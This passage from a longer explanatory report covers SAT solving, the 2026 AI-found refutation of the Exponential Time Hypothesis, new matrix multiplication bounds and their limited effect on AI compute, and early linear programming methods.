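The largest effect was on checking chips and programs. In 1999 Armin Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking, which turns a design into a formula that is satisfiable if the design can reach a forbidden state within k steps. A satisfying assignment gives a full record of the bug, and if there is none, the design is safe for k steps. Solvers like Chaff made this practical for designs of industrial size, and the same approach works for programs once their loops are written out a fixed number of times. By 2022 Amazon was running about a billion queries a day through solvers that build on SAT, to check who could access its customers' data.

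Mathematicians used solvers for problems with a huge but finite number of cases. One question was whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Trying all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings is infeasible. Their solver took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a 200-terabyte proof. The solver resembles Gödel's machine for deciding yes-or-no questions, but people first had to find a finite question whose answer would settle the infinite one.

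Planning was the application closest to general AI. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed planning as satisfiability in 1992, well before Chaff, and planners of this kind improved as solvers did. Their SATPLAN won the track for shortest plans at the 2004 International Planning Competition. If ten trucks have to deliver ten packages among twenty places, each step has 2,000 possible loadings (a package, a truck and a place), as many unloadings, and 3,800 drives between places. A twenty-step plan needs about 166,000 variables to represent these actions and the locations of the trucks and packages. A good solver can often handle a formula of that size.

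The formula exists only because someone listed every place, action and effect in advance. A robot in a kitchen has no such list, and a faster solver doesn't supply one. Most AI research in the 2000s concerned this missing part, such as recognizing objects in images or words in speech, where the main difficulty was turning raw data into symbols.

A solver could in principle have helped with learning too, by finding the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples. But the formula needs a variable for the output of every gate on every example. A circuit of 1,000 gates and 60,000 small images would need 60 million variables, plus more to describe how the gates connect. These formulas are also much harder to solve than chip-checking formulas of the same size. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov et al., 2022) reports that finding a circuit of seven gates takes almost no time, while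 a search for one of thirteen may take more than a week. A network that recognizes images performs many thousands of operations, so even after the speedups since the 1990s, solvers were still far too slow to learn one this way.

Researchers in the field had not forecast a general jump. *Ten Challenges in Propositional Reasoning and Search* (1997), by Selman, Kautz and David McAllester, set technical goals for the field, such as proving that a hard random formula with 700 variables has no solution. Impagliazzo's 1995 forecast of science-fiction abilities was about an algorithm that solves every input efficiently. Chaff never came near meeting that condition, and solvers of its type provably can't.

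The proof goes back to 1985, before GRASP existed. When a solver of this type reports that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses form a proof by resolution, a simple rule that combines two clauses into a third. Armin Haken showed that some formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. His formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The timetable with four exams that all clash and only three slots is a small case of this. A solver finds the contradiction at once at that size, but with a few dozen exams and one slot too few, a plain version of Chaff would search for longer than anyone could wait, even though a person could find the contradiction by counting the exams and the slots.

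### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Meanwhile, theorists were improving worst-case bounds with separate methods. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) recounts that the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm of 1985 solves 3-SAT in about φⁿ steps, where φ is the golden ratio, 1.618. Later randomized algorithms reached about 1.307ⁿ. These bounds are about 2^(0.69n) and 2^(0.39n), so the running time doubles with roughly every one and a half added variables under the first algorithm and every two and a half under the later ones.

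The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would limit this kind of progress. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The constant might be 0.3 or 0.001, but no sequence of better algorithms could push it to zero. A stronger version states that as k, the number of alternatives in each clause, grows, the best possible running time for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ.

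Both statements are stronger than P ≠ NP, and theorists used them to argue that known algorithms for other problems were about as good as possible. For example, one way to find k people who all know each other in a network of n people is to check every group of k, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. If the hypothesis held, no algorithm could do much better. Williams thought the stronger version was false, but in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* he called that a minority opinion.

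In October 2026 AI models refuted both. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its own algorithm on October 26, a day before Anthropic published. Both companies released computer-checked proofs, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The algorithms run in time

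2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where O(…) allows for an unknown constant multiplier in the exponent. They also do more than the hypothesis required, since they count all the solutions of a formula instead of only finding out whether one exists.

The refutation works because log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, but it shrinks extremely slowly. The real hidden constants are far larger than 1, but even with a constant of exactly 1 and natural logarithms, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables and 0.67n for a billion. It would drop below the 0.39n of the best earlier algorithms only at about 10⁷⁹ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

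### The idea behind the proof

Counting solutions is easier when a formula splits into separate parts. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause mentions variables from both, a program can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two numbers. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split, because their clauses connect all the variables.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains how OpenAI's main algorithm handles a formula that doesn't split into parts with no shared variables. The algorithm gradually changes the formula into one that does split, solves that one, and works back to the answer for the original. The paper's example has three variables, here called X, Y and Z, and two clauses, "X or Y" and "Y or Z". This formula doesn't split because both clauses contain Y. Five of the eight possible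 settings of the variables satisfy both clauses.

If true is 1 and false is 0, a clause such as "Y or Z" has the score 1 − (1 − Y)(1 − Z), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The product of all the clauses' scores, summed over all settings of the variables, is the number of solutions. The next step is to replace Y, in the second clause only, with the mixture (1 − T)·Y + T·Z, where T is a number that can be increased from 0.

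- If Z is 1, the second clause scores 1 whatever T is. The first clause holds for three of the four settings of X and Y, so these settings contribute 3.
- If Z is 0, the second clause scores (1 − T)·Y. Only the two settings with Y = 1 count, and the first clause holds for both, so they contribute 2(1 − T).

The total is 5 − 2T, which at T = 0 is the true count, 5. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "Z or Z", which shares no variable with the first, so the program can get the total by multiplying two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The total is a straight line in T, so its value at T = 1 and its slope, −2, are enough to recover the 5 at T = 0.

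For a larger formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree, so the algorithm needs more information to reconstruct it. At several settings of T where the formula nearly splits, it computes the polynomial's value, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. No single setting of T can cut every link in a hard formula. The algorithm therefore uses a few summaries of each group of variables, such as how many are true, and allows clauses in other groups to depend on them. For every combination of summary values, it counts each group separately.

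Large groups take long to count, small groups need more summaries, and using fewer settings of T means computing more rates of change, each of which takes more work than the last. The difficult part of OpenAI's proof is a construction that keeps all three amounts of work well below 2ⁿ. It divides the variables into a number of groups that grows roughly like √log n / (log log n)². For a million variables, this formula gives about 0.5, which is less than one group. Leaving constants aside, it reaches two groups only when n has around 25,000 digits. Below some such size, the variables can't be split, and the method is a complicated way of trying every setting.

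This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the one OpenAI announced. An appendix to OpenAI's paper proves the announced bound by combining small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm uses the same kind of method as the appendix.

Other researchers have since made the proof easier to follow. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a version within days, and Fortnow praised them for aiming for simplicity rather than the best bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). They used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and formalize their sketches, but say the main ideas were their own.

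### When the new algorithms would start to help

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, one of the researchers behind the time-leap comparison, used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithms stop trying every assignment of values to the variables. In Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the threshold is 2^131,071 variables and clauses for the algorithm in the appendix, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and about 2^(10¹⁰) variables for the algorithm in the main text.

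Dias and Lima traced the constants through the appendix and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over exhaustive search (2ⁿ) only above about 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses, a number roughly 300 million digits long. They also calculated how the threshold for the general bound depends on its hidden constant. The bound would beat exhaustive search above 10³² variables if the constant were 2, above 10¹²⁶ if it were 3, and above 10³⁵¹⁷ if it were 10.

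Anthropic's algorithm has smaller thresholds, which Majdoddin (2026) has already lowered a great deal in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Majdoddin used Claude models to search for improvements and compared the results with the best earlier algorithms, a tougher standard than exhaustive search. The figures below use only the main term of each bound, so the true crossover sizes may be higher.

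| Formulas | Crossover size as published | After the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^420 clauses |
| Any 3-SAT formula (estimate) | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The improved paper lowered the threshold from 2^33,858 to 2^420 less than two weeks after the original was published, so early thresholds can be a poor guide to later ones. But 2^420 is still about 10¹²⁶, and it applies to formulas with one clause per variable, which are usually easy in practice. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and at that ratio the improved algorithm beats even exhaustive search only above 2^10,766 clauses.

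Further tuning can't close the gap. Majdoddin proved that no "grid algorithm", a class that includes Anthropic's method and all his variants of it, can gain on general 3-SAT formulas below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. Lowering that threshold would take a new kind of building block, which nobody has found, and he argues that even that might not be enough. OpenAI's appendix algorithm lies outside that class, but its constant is a hundred to ten thousand times too large. He estimates that plausible improvements, which he hasn't proved, would still leave its crossover near 2^370,000.

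OpenAI's main method also has limits. Dias and Lima showed that the version that scores each clause directly, as in the example with X, Y and Z, needs at least 2^(c√n) steps on typical random formulas, for some constant c above zero. This is because each link that the algorithm cuts has a weight that can be zero at only a few settings of T, so at some setting most links remain. In the example, the weight of Y in the second clause was 1 − T, which is zero only at T = 1. This limit doesn't apply to the version in OpenAI's appendix.

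The refutation has mainly affected other theorems. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds and perhaps thousands of published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis. Those bounds have lost their support, but as Fortnow points out, this doesn't make them false. Brunner and colleagues propose rebuilding them on the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove this hypothesis equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't refute this claim because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

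Disproving that hypothesis too might have no practical effect. For a formula with a million variables, an algorithm that took 2^(n^0.9) steps would need about 2^251,000 steps, compared with 2^386,000 for the best earlier worst-case algorithm. Practical solvers already solve many industrial formulas with that many variables.

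## Matrix multiplication and its share of the work in AI

Matrix multiplication is a better candidate than SAT solving for making language models much cheaper to train or run, because the models spend most of their arithmetic on it. SAT solvers play almost no part in either process, so neither breakthrough in SAT could have that effect. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of several thousand numbers, and its layers multiply these lists by large tables of learned numbers, called weights. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's models settled how fast matrix multiplication can become in theory, so there is now a proven limit on how much any future algorithm could reduce the arithmetic needed.

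### Seven products instead of eight

Each entry of a matrix product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top left entry of the product is ae + bg. The product has four entries and each takes two multiplications, for a total of eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The table shows the seven multiplications for a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) times one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

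| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| P2 | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| P3 | a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| P4 | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| P5 | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| P6 | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| P7 | (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Adding and subtracting these gives all four entries:

- top left: P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 = 19
- top right: P3 + P5 = 22
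- bottom left: P2 + P4 = 43
- bottom right: P1 − P2 + P3 + P6 = 50

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four, so it is a poor choice when a to h are single numbers. It saves time when they are large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far longer than adding them. The formulas still hold for matrices because they never swap the order of two factors. *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* explains that this condition lets such an algorithm work at any size.

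A program can therefore cut a 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks, multiply the blocks with seven products, and use the same method inside each product. That takes 49 multiplications instead of 64. Doubling the size multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so a matrix with n = 2ᵏ rows takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n to the power log₂ 7. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) gives this exponent as just under 2.808. Later researchers also looked for savings on small matrices that they could repeat on large ones. Virginia Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that it is hard for a human to look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best algorithm.

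### From 2.81 to exactly 2.25

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest exponent for which an algorithm can multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^ω operations, up to arbitrarily small margins in the exponent. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. The table shows how the best proven upper bound on ω fell. Its last column compares each bound with the schoolbook n³ at n = 4,096, a typical size in language models, assuming every constant factor is one.

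| Year | Result | Bound on ω | Saving at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 5-fold |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.780 | 6-fold |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 53-fold |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 180-fold |
| Early 2026 | refinements of the 1990 method | 2.3712 | 187-fold |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 512-fold |

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) describes the scheme behind the bounds on the exponent from 1979 to early 2026. An identity computes several matrix products together, either exactly or with an arbitrarily small error, and combining many copies of the identity amplifies the saving. After 1990 the scheme yielded little more, lowering the exponent by only 0.004 in 36 years. In 2015 researchers proved that a broad family of such refinements could never lower it below about 2.308.

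OpenAI's proof goes through the multiplication of polynomials, which is unusually cheap. A small example shows how this helps with matrices. Multiply x + yz, where z is the variable, by p + εqz + εrz² + sz³, where ε is a tiny number. The result has five coefficients:

- constant term: xp
- z: yp + εxq
- z²: ε(xr + yq)
- z³: xs + εyr
- z⁴: ys

Apart from the tiny terms, the first two coefficients are x and y multiplied by p, the last two are x and y multiplied by s, and the middle one, divided by ε, is xr + yq. Together these give three small matrix products: a column times a number, another column times a number, and a row times a column. Computing them separately takes six multiplications, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. A program can multiply the two polynomials with only five, by evaluating both at five values of z, multiplying the results, and finding the one polynomial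 that fits. Repeating the calculation for several values of ε then removes the error. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) call the general version of this step "tripling" in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*.

OpenAI's original argument did not supply an algorithm. As Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*, it bounds the exponent through an abstract theory of such products, without giving a way to multiply matrices. The result was also limited to complex numbers. Other researchers soon filled both gaps:

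- On October 22 Amanov and colleagues proved the bound over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) did so by another route in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.
- On October 27 Amir Shpilka posted *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), and three days later Pass published an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic.
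- *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extended the bound to algorithms whose fixed coefficients are all whole numbers.

Pass gives no crossover size but calls the algorithm "galactic", with enormous constants. The constants are so large because the basic saving is so small. In one case from the paper, 30 polynomial multiplications do the work of 32. The polynomials have 10 coefficients each, but one factor of every product has to grow to 11, so each multiplication takes 20 steps instead of 19. The total is 600 steps instead of 608, a saving of 1.3%. Using polynomials in many variables compounds the saving, but a later stage of the construction can lose almost a factor of two. At 1.3% per variable, recovering a factor of two takes 53 variables, by which point the algorithm has to handle about 10⁸⁰ products at once. Other settings save more per variable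 and need far fewer products, so a careful designer could do much better. Still, nothing in the construction suggests a crossover near the matrix sizes that AI uses.

Many researchers had expected the exponent, ω, to fall to 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions on this as based on how people felt the world should be. On November 24, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the best earlier lower bounds showed only that the number of multiplications must exceed n² by a constant factor, such as 2.5, which did not rule out an exponent of 2.

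The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network of small components that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem shows that such networks have a minimum size, so the faster algorithm can't exist. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof than by the value of ω, since he had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP. OpenAI released a computer-checked version of the theorem about the exponent. Go Check Yourself rebuilt it from scratch in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and two separate proof checkers accepted it.

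### The most that a better algorithm could save

OpenAI's written proof also gives a bound for each particular size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. The schoolbook method takes n³, so no algorithm can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of

n³ / (n^(9/4)/2) = 2·n^(3/4)

For n = 4,096, or 2¹², the schoolbook method takes 2³⁶ multiplications, about 69 billion. The lower bound is 2²⁶, about 67 million, so no algorithm could reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 1,024. That maximum factor is about 76 for n = 128 and about 2,900 for n = 16,384.

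A thousandfold saving would be a huge jump in the speed of matrix multiplication, if anyone could achieve it. At n = 4,096, Strassen's method applied all the way down to single numbers takes 7¹² multiplications, a fivefold saving over the schoolbook method. Counting additions too, the saving falls to 1.4-fold. Switching to the schoolbook method for 8 by 8 blocks raises it to about 2.5-fold, so about half of the fivefold saving is lost even before accounting for hardware.

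Language models often multiply matrices of very unequal shapes, which lowers the limit on how much a better algorithm could save. When a model writes text for one user, it multiplies each 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights by a single list of 4,096 numbers. Every weight has to be multiplied by something, so 2²⁴ multiplications are unavoidable, and the schoolbook method already uses that many. If a server handles 64 users together, an ideal algorithm could share work among them, but it could save at most a factor of 64. The new results help in this range. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n-by-n matrix by one with √n columns takes barely more than n² steps, and when n is 4,096, √n is 64. Again, this leaves out the constant factor.

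The lower bound applies only to algorithms that multiply any two matrices exactly. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so developers already save work with shortcuts the bound doesn't cover, such as rounding weights to a few bits or skipping those close to zero. These shortcuts change the model's output, so developers have to test each one on each model, whereas a faster exact algorithm would work for every model without such tests.

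### Why chips gain less than the count

A processor has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its main memory. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the schoolbook way takes about 137 billion operations, or 0.14 milliseconds at full speed. Reading the two matrices and writing the answer moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would speed up less than fivefold, unless the data were already on the chip.

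Fast algorithms also add memory traffic. One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, which saves about 0.017 milliseconds in this example. If the chip does the 18 block additions one after another, reading and writing main memory each time, they take about 0.135 milliseconds. Strassen's method then takes nearly twice as long as the standard method. At these speeds, it matches the standard method only at around n = 32,000.

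Careful programming can avoid most of this traffic. In 2018 Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn merged the additions into the multiplication routine on an earlier Nvidia chip, the V100. Their version of Strassen's method beat Nvidia's library once n reached about 1,536 and ran up to 1.11 times as fast, close to the maximum of 1.14 for one level of the method. However, they used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Most AI work now runs on special circuits that multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers by the schoolbook method. Additions outside those circuits run on general-purpose units, which are roughly fifteen times slower on the H100.

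Low precision also causes rounding errors. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, slightly more than the 16-bit format common in AI. Let a = 1, b = 0, f = 1.5 and h = 10,000 in Strassen's formulas. The top right entry should be af + bh = 1.5, which the schoolbook method returns. Strassen's method first computes f − h = −9,998.5, which rounds to −10,000. P3 is then −10,000 and P5 is 10,000, so their sum is 0. Whole-number formats have a related problem. An 8-bit number can hold values from −128 to 127, so the sum of 100 and 100 does not fit in the format that the multiplying circuit accepts.

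These obstacles could be reduced. A chip designer could build Strassen's additions into the circuits, and the growth in rounding error matters less at one or two levels of recursion than at twelve. But one level saves at most an eighth of the multiplications, and two save less than a quarter, which is a modest gain for redesigning a chip.

### What machine search has found

Researchers have used AI to look for better versions of Strassen's trick since well before the 2026 proofs. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search as a game in which each move adds one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. It found a method for 4-by-4 matrices that takes 47 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is no use for neural networks. According to *Article Review*, a forum post on AlphaTensor, the system kept its algorithms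 practical by restricting the fixed coefficients to a small set of values, such as 0, 1 and 2, that a computer can multiply by with very little computation. DeepMind also had AlphaTensor search for algorithms that ran quickly on particular chips, and reported that these multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than commonly used methods.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up Gemini's training, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Used recursively, the method has an exponent of 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it swaps the order of factors and so can't be applied to blocks. Some headlines incorrectly presented AlphaEvolve's result as the first advance on the problem in 56 years.

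AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time came from a better rule for cutting a large matrix multiplication into tiles that fit the chip, not from that discovery. The rule leaves the number of multiplications unchanged.

Work on algorithms with usable block sizes continued in 2026, with small gains. A February entry in an online catalogue, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, multiplies a 4-by-9 matrix by a 9-by-10 one with 250 multiplications instead of 360. That saves 31%, about as much as three levels of Strassen's method save on 8-by-8 blocks. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) cites an algorithm by Oded Schwartz and Eyal Zwecher that works on 44-by-44 blocks. Its exponent, about 2.773, is the lowest of any exact method with blocks smaller than 1,000. Schwartz and Zwecher noticed that some of the smaller multiplications inside an older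 algorithm together form a matrix product, which a fast method can speed up again. With equal constant factors, their algorithm would be only 1.3 times as fast as Strassen's method on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Over the decades in which the theoretical exponent fell from 2.81 to 2.25, the exponent for blocks of practical size fell by less than 0.04.

### How much of the work is multiplication

In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Andrei Ivanov and colleagues measured how long each type of operation took when training BERT, an early language model from Google, on a chip. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Most of the remaining time went to steps that do little arithmetic but read and write a lot of data, such as rescaling the numbers between layers.

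The share has probably risen since then for computation on a single chip, because engineers have merged many of the small steps and models have become wider. But large training runs also spend time sending data between chips. Meta reported that its Llama 3 training runs in 2024 used 38 to 43% of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed. At full speed, the multiplications would have filled only about 40% of the time. They run more slowly in practice, so their true share was higher, but it can't be calculated from this figure alone.

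Amdahl's law limits how much a whole program can speed up, based on the share of its running time spent on the part being accelerated. The table uses three possible shares for matrix multiplication and three speedups: 1.14-fold, from one level of Strassen's method with no overhead; 4.6-fold, the gain that memory traffic allows in the H100 example; and unlimited, where multiplication takes no time.

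| Share of the time spent multiplying | 1.14-fold | 4.6-fold | Free multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.08 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.13 | 3.9 | 20 |

If matrix multiplication takes up 60% of training time, reducing that time to zero would make training only 2.5 times as fast. If progress from all sources is threefold a year, that equals about ten months of progress. With a share of 95%, it would equal nearly three years, which would be a very large advance in AI but still below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. The more realistic 4.6-fold gain in multiplication speed would equal between seven and fifteen months, depending on the share. No known algorithm comes close to that gain on matrices of this size.

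### Whether the share would stay fixed

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep running the same program. If multiplication became much faster, developers would build models that use more of it. John Gustafson made this point about parallel computers in 1988, when he observed that people with faster machines tend to run larger problems in the same time rather than the same problem in less time. Language models are partly a product of this tendency, since their design suits chips that multiply matrices well.

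Doubling the width of a model, which is the length of the lists it works with, roughly quadruples the multiplications per token but only doubles the rescaling and similar steps. If multiplication took 60% of the running time and became ten times faster, the same model would run 2.2 times as fast. A developer could instead keep the time per token the same and make the model 1.9 times as wide, which would give it about 3.8 times as many weights. If multiplication took no time at all, the original model would run 2.5 times as fast, or a developer could make it 2.5 times as wide, with 6.25 times as many weights.

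The objection is right that a fixed share understates the gain, by a factor of 2.5 in the extreme case. The gain is still limited, because the other steps take time. The calculation also overstates the gain, because it leaves out the resources needed to store, update and move the extra weights, which grow with the number of weights. How much more a larger model can do depends on how ability responds to computation, which is a separate question.

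Hardware has already provided one test of a sudden speedup in matrix multiplication. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits to the V100 that multiplied matrices at up to 125 trillion operations a second, about eight times the speed of the chip's general-purpose units in 32-bit arithmetic. This gain was larger than any algorithm had delivered in practice, and it arrived in a single product. Nvidia told programmers to expect up to threefold faster training on the models with the most arithmetic, which is what Amdahl's law gives if matrix multiplication takes about 76% of the running time. Developers then built models with larger matrix products, as Gustafson's argument would suggest. But they had to design and train those models first, so the benefit arrived over several years, alongside bigger budgets and better training methods.

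## Linear programming and the fast Fourier transform: forecasts and outcomes

The effects of the 2026 results on SAT and matrix multiplication won't be clear for years. Three older algorithms have been known for decades, so we can compare what people predicted with what happened. Two of them, from 1979 and 1984, solve linear programs and made front-page news. The third, the fast Fourier transform of 1965, drew little notice outside science and engineering but had much wider effects. Meanwhile, linear-programming software became thousands of times faster through improvements that few people outside the field heard about.

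### How linear programming works

A linear program is a problem of finding the best way to use limited resources when benefits and resource use are proportional to the amounts involved. Suppose a bakery earns $300 from a batch of bread and $200 from a batch of cakes. It has flour for three batches of bread, sugar for three batches of cakes and four hours of oven time, and each batch takes an hour. With x batches of bread and y of cakes, the task is to make 300x + 200y as large as possible while keeping x ≤ 3, y ≤ 3 and x + y ≤ 4, with neither x nor y below zero.

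On a graph, the possible plans fill a shape with five corners: (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). One of the corners is always a best plan, because profit rises steadily in one direction. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from one corner to a better one. Here it goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0), which earns $900, and then to (3, 1), which earns $1,100. Both corners next to (3, 1) earn less, at $900, so the method stops there.

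Real problems can have millions of variables and too many corners to check, but the simplex method usually visits only a small fraction of the corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the method visits every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added variable. Theorists therefore wanted to know whether any method could solve every linear program in polynomial time.

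### Khachiyan's ellipsoid method

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that one could. His method starts with an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) large enough to contain the best plan, and tests the plan at its center. If that plan breaks a limit, such as the oven time, the method discards the half of the ellipse on the wrong side; otherwise it discards the half with lower profits. It then draws a new ellipse around the remaining half and repeats the test.

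In the ellipsoid method with two variables, each ellipse has 77% of the area of the one before. With n variables, each step shrinks the volume by only about one part in 2n, or 0.05% for 1,000 variables. Finding one more decimal digit of all 1,000 variables means shrinking the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about 4.6 million steps. Each step updates a table of a million numbers, so a computer that updates a million numbers a second would need about 53 days for each digit. The simplex method usually needs only a few thousand steps for a problem with 1,000 constraints.

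Many people tried to make the method practical, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), none of their implementations performed satisfactorily. The method did become an important tool for proving that other problems have polynomial algorithms.

*Revisiting "The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979"* (2026), published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, traces how news of Khachiyan's result spread. Khachiyan published four pages without proofs in a Soviet journal in February 1979. In May, Eugene Lawler, a computer scientist at Berkeley, saw a blurry photocopy at a conference in Germany and sent a rough translation to about a dozen American colleagues. Péter Gács and László Lovász examined the paper that summer and worked out the missing proofs within days.

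An article in *Science* then loosely connected the result to the traveling salesman problem. *The Guardian* reported that Khachiyan had solved "one of the most baffling problems in computer calculation", and on November 7 a front-page story in *The New York Times* suggested that the discovery could affect secret codes. Dantzig told the paper that almost every department of the US government had called. A radio host asked the mathematician Ronald Graham whether the discovery would change the life of every man, woman and child in America.

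In *The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979*, Lawler (1980) collected these errors and blamed the *Guardian* story on a careless misreading of *Science*. A linear program can have a solution that uses half of a road, which is not allowed in a traveling salesman tour. A polynomial-time method for the traveling salesman problem would have proved P = NP, and Khachiyan had not claimed such a result.

Some specialists also expected too much of Khachiyan's method. *Linear Programming is a Shrinking Watermelon and Optimality is a Black Hole*, an article in an operations research journal, called it "a new contender for the throne" that Dantzig held, when nobody had shown that it was competitive on real problems.

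### Karmarkar's interior-point method

Five years later, in April 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T's Bell Laboratories presented a polynomial method that did work on real problems. The mathematician Schrijver recorded the claim, made at the presentation, that it was about 50 times as fast as the simplex method on the largest problems tested. Its worst-case guarantee was also better than Khachiyan's, by a factor proportional to the size of the problem.

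Karmarkar's method moves through the middle of the shape instead of along its edges. The easiest version to explain uses a barrier, a penalty for getting close to a limit. Suppose the bakery makes only bread, earns 3 (in hundreds of dollars) per batch and can make at most three batches. Instead of maximizing 3x, the method maximizes

3x + μ · ln(3 − x)

where μ is a positive number that the method gradually lowers. The logarithm plunges as x approaches 3, so the best x is always a little below the limit, at 3 − μ/3. With μ = 3 the answer is 2 batches, with μ = 0.3 it is 2.9, and with μ = 0.03 it is 2.99. Methods of this type typically need only a few dozen steps even for huge problems, but each step involves solving a large system of equations.

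Gleick (1984) reported the discovery for *The New York Times* that November. Graham, Karmarkar's director at Bell Labs, predicted that "a whole industry" would grow out of it. American Airlines hoped to use the method for crew schedules and fuel planning, and Exxon was studying it for refineries. Richard Karp, a leading theorist at Berkeley, said it was a big surprise that such a method had proved practically important. Dantzig more cautiously called it a remarkable theoretical result with a lot of promise, but added that "the results are not all in yet."

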